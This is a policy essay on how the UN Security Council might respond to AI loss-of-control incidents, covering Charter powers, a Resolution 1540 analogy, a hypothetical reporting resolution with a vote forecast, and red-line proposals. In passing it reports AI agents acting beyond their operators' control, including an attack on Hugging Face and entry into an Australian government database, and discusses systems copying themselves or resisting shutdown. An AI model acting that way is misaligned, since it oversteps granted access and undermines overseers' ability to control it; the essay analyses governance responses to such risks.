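There is no fixed legal test for a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the Council's decisions that such a threat exists as political rather than strictly legal, and cites the 2014 Ebola outbreak as an example of how broadly the Council has interpreted the term. In resolution 2177, the Council called the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. That is a helpful precedent for an AI system that escapes without anyone having ordered an attack, because a virus has no intentions and no government behind it. But the Council did not use its Chapter VII powers against Ebola, and in 2020 it said only that COVID-19 was "likely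 to endanger" peace.

*Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation's study of the Council and AI, says the relationship between AI and Article 39 remains "underdeveloped". The attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult first case, because it did little damage and OpenAI could still switch off its agents. Australia might have a better case under Article 34, because an American company's agent had entered a government database and the article requires only a risk of friction between states.

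If the Council found a threat, its orders would bind governments, which would have to make companies comply. Article 41 mentions interrupting "other means of communication", and some lawyers read this as covering digital networks. The Council could therefore tell states to disconnect a data centre or stop selling chips to its owner. That power would matter most if an AI system had copied itself to computers in many countries and some governments were refusing to disconnect them. It would help much less in the first few hours, when operators would have to act before diplomats had agreed on a text.

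### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Council has previously ordered all states to regulate private actors. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In early 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology through a smuggling network. Treaties on these weapons mainly bound states, and Khan's network had shown how much private dealers could help spread them.

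The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, acting under Chapter VII. Every state had to:

- refuse support to non-state actors trying to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them
- pass and enforce laws against such attempts
- keep account of related materials, protect them, and control their export and movement across borders.

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors compliance. Governments report to it on their laws, and a small group of experts helps it record each state's measures and match states that need help with those offering it. The committee has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Nearly all states have reported at least once, but reporting a law does not show that anyone enforces it.

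Morocco suggested a similar approach to AI in the Council's September 2025 debate. According to Security Council Report, Morocco was referring to AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. The comparison with Resolution 1540 is strongest for this kind of misuse, because a government could punish someone for seeking AI help with a biological weapon much as it punishes someone for seeking the weapon.

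Part of the comparison also applies to loss of control. Private companies build AI systems, an accident in one country can harm another, and one lax government could undermine everyone else's rules. Resolution 1540 leaves each state to write its own laws, which would suit governments that regulate AI in different ways.

But resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council wrote it for smugglers and terrorists, whereas the most likely source of a loss of control is a lawful company doing lawful research. The Council could also rely on existing treaties to define chemical and biological weapons, but no treaty defines an uncontrollable AI system, and researchers have no agreed test for one.

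The politics differ even more. In 2004 the five permanent members were all recognised nuclear powers, and the resolution was meant to keep nuclear weapons from others. A resolution on loss of control would restrict companies in the United States and China, and each government wants its own companies to succeed.

### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

Suppose France proposed a modest resolution in which the Council found that AI agents acting across borders outside their operators' control can threaten the peace. The resolution would order each state to make AI developers on its territory report such incidents within three days. The state would also have to warn any country affected. A committee modelled on the 1540 committee would collect summaries.

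This is close to what all four briefers wanted in September 2026. Here is how the Council's members in December 2026 might vote, judging by what they have said and done:

| Members | Likely vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom | Yes | Both named loss of control in September 2026 and want common rules |
| Denmark, Greece | Probably yes | They joined France in a statement on AI in December 2025 |
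| Panama, Somalia | Probably yes | In 2025 Panama asked for an international framework and Somalia for clear global standards |
| Latvia, Liberia | Leaning yes | Latvia belongs to the European Union, which is introducing its own reporting rules; Liberia warned against hesitation |
| Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan | Unclear | None has a well-known position on compulsory reporting |
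| China | Abstention or no | It wants the UN to lead, but each country to choose its own rules |
| Russia | No or abstention | It doubts that AI belongs in the Council and wants national controls |
| United States | No | It rejects international authority over AI |

That gives eight likely votes in favour. France would need one more, from China or one of the four undecided members, which looks achievable. But the estimate would soon be out of date, because Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council on 31 December.

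The United States would probably veto the draft. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). A committee that receives reports on American companies would closely resemble such a structure.

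The United States does not object to reporting incidents as such, since it has agreed to a channel for them with China. France might therefore try a second draft that "calls upon" states to warn one another and creates no committee. States could send the warnings through the UN's existing directory of contacts for cyber incidents, for which 121 governments had named a contact by January 2026. Russia might also find this easier to accept, since it encouraged Lebanon to use the same directory in September 2024, when Lebanon complained to the Council that exploding communication devices had killed civilians.

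The second draft might avoid a veto, but it would no longer require anyone to report incidents, and it would do nothing about those that a company hides from its own government. France could instead insist on the binding draft and let the United States veto it. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, so the American government would face public pressure to explain why countries should not have to warn one another about escaped AI agents.

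### Weaker steps, and which ones the Council has taken

| Step | What it needs | Taken by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all 15 members | Not on AI itself; the Council adopted one on scientific developments in October 2024 |
| Joint statement by some members | Only the members that sign it | Yes, by four members on 31 December 2025 |
| Regular briefings on AI | Enough support to schedule them | No, although Slovenia, among others, had asked for them |
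| Informal expert group | One or more members willing to run it | Yes, on technology in general, from November 2026 |
| Advice from the Scientific Panel | An invitation or request | Partly; Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, briefed the Council in September 2026 |
| Discussion of a single incident in private | A member willing to raise it | None publicly known on loss of control |
| Investigation under Article 34 | Nine votes and no veto | No |

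The negotiations over the 2024 statement show how little all 15 members could accept. According to Security Council Report, early drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on situations before the Council, and referred to expert advice. Members removed both passages. They also dropped the word "anticipate", leaving a promise to take scientific advances into account. This was a serious cut for loss of control, because the Council may have little chance to act after the event. Technology was still a difficult subject in September 2026, when members' talks over the "new tech language" in a statement on terrorism were reportedly tense, according to Global Issues.

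Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece avoided this problem at the end of 2025 by speaking only for themselves. They acknowledged significant risks from the irresponsible use of AI and promised to keep following what AI meant for the Council's work. Allison Pytlak, in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, thinks they made it possible for members to monitor these risks without first settling whether the Council should govern AI. But a promise by four members does not commit the other 11, and "irresponsible use" poorly describes a system that escapes a careful user's control.

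The expert group is more promising. Security Council Report recommended one in March 2026, partly because members can start such a group without a resolution or every member's consent. It pointed to the group on protecting civilians, which began informally in 2009 and has since met regularly before the Council renews peacekeeping mandates. An equivalent group on AI would meet after each serious incident, with engineers who could explain what happened.

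The Council could also make more use of the Scientific Panel. António Guterres told members in November that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence and that they must use it, Xinhua reported. The Panel answers to the General Assembly and covers only non-military AI, so the Council cannot simply give it orders. The Council could invite the co-chairs every year, or ask for a brief on how an AI incident in one country might spread to others. The permanent members would give up almost nothing, and the Council would no longer have to wait for France or another interested member to hold the presidency.

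### The case for using the Council

In September 2026, Bengio warned the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone", The News International reports. If an escaped system can attack computers anywhere, even a country with excellent laws depends on other countries. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, also considered the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. One objection is that many cross-border problems are handled outside the Security Council. Airlines, for example, follow common safety rules that a specialised agency administers, and cross-border harm would equally justify an agency for AI. That is reasonable, but no such agency exists for AI, and the Advisory Body decided against proposing one in 2024.

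Another reason for the Council to act, according to Security Council Report, is that it can make binding decisions and use tools such as sanctions to put agreed rules into effect. The Assembly can only make recommendations. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt objected that the Council should not be a "legislative body" setting rules for everyone else. Pakistan had made a similar complaint about resolution 1540, although it voted for the text. Their objection is strong against permanent rules on how companies may build AI, but weaker against an emergency order after a particular system has escaped, because the Charter created the Council to respond to particular dangers.

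The Council also brings the main AI powers together. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both said that countries should set safeguards through the Council, according to Borenstein and Peltz. The American government has been more willing to attend there than elsewhere. It sent Kratsios to the Council two years running, but it did not speak for itself at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and Klare (2026) reports that it stayed away from the Assembly's talks on military AI that June. One objection is that Kratsios went to the Council to reject global governance, and that the United States and China went outside the UN to make their own arrangement on incidents. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI, though it had not been excluded.

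The Center on International Cooperation argues that debates matter even when they produce no decision. If states keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, it may gradually become part of customary international law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. This could well happen for weapons, where dozens of governments have used the phrase. It is much further off for loss of control, because few states have named the danger and none can show a consistent practice of preventing it.

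### The case against

The veto is the most serious objection. The Center on International Cooperation says the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a new subsidiary body on AI, and recommends adapting existing tools instead. A defender of the Council could answer that every other forum would face the same disagreement, since a treaty that the United States and China refused to join would leave out most of the leading developers. But other countries could still adopt that treaty and begin to follow it, whereas a vetoed resolution has no legal effect.

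In a commentary on the September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center criticised the UN for relying on procedures from "an era of telegrams". The Council first debated small arms as a subject in 1999 and took 14 years to adopt a resolution on them. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took only 17 days to order all states to act against the financing of terrorism. The delay depends mostly on whether the permanent members agree. In 2020, the Council took more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic to adopt its first resolution on COVID-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed over how to refer to that organisation. This precedent is discouraging because the same two governments would have to agree in an AI emergency.

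The same commentary points out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. India, Brazil and every African country lack a permanent seat, and governments that already feel excluded from AI would have good reason to resent rules written by the countries that dominate it. The Council can partly answer this by consulting more widely, though states outside the Council would still have no vote. Before it adopted resolution 1540, it held an open debate in which about 50 states spoke.

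Brazil has warned that concentrating the discussion of AI in the Council would treat it too much as a security issue, and Russia says the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere. Security Council Report responds with the example of small arms and light weapons. Governments agreed on general commitments at a conference the Assembly had convened, and the Council applied them to particular conflicts through arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates. The same division for AI would leave general safety rules to the Assembly and emergencies to the Council.

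That division assumes that the Assembly can agree on rules. In late November 2026 one of its committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. Kommersant also reports that Russia wrote the draft, that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that the full Assembly would consider it in December. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. France and Britain want more international action on loss of control than Russia does, but the European Union's objection shows that support for a UN role depends partly on who proposes it.

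These arguments support a narrow role for the Council. It should prepare for an incident that threatens several countries, and hear from experts often enough to recognise one. It is badly suited to writing detailed safety standards, which need frequent revision and the consent of countries that are not Council members.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known recent proposal for binding limits bypasses the Council. Two non-profit organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio and Maria Ressa, who later became co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, and Zeng Yi, who briefed the Council in 2023.

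The organisers do not endorse a particular list, but two of their examples concern loss of control. One would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them.

The rule on self-improvement and the termination principle both need tighter wording. A company could satisfy the first by authorising self-improvement, even if nobody could predict the result. OpenAI's agents might have passed a test of the second, because OpenAI could shut them down as soon as it noticed what they were doing. A useful rule would also have to require developers to detect such behaviour.

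The organisers envisage enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced AI, and an international body that verifies compliance. They suggested that by the end of 2026 the Assembly could adopt a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start negotiating on their own. They cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as evidence that smaller countries can make binding law without the largest military powers.

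That precedent is weaker for AI. A country that gives up landmines protects people on its own territory whatever the United States or China does, but a country without a frontier AI developer protects hardly anyone by promising not to build an uncontrollable system. A coalition would need leverage over the countries that do have such developers, for example by refusing to let companies sell AI in its markets unless they accept the limits. The European Union and India together might be a large enough market for that threat to work.

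In early December 2026, less than a month before the end-of-year deadline, governments still had not agreed on red lines. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants a broader agreement, a global framework for managing AI risks, by late 2027. He will have left office by then, and the Council has not given his successor a mandate to pursue it.
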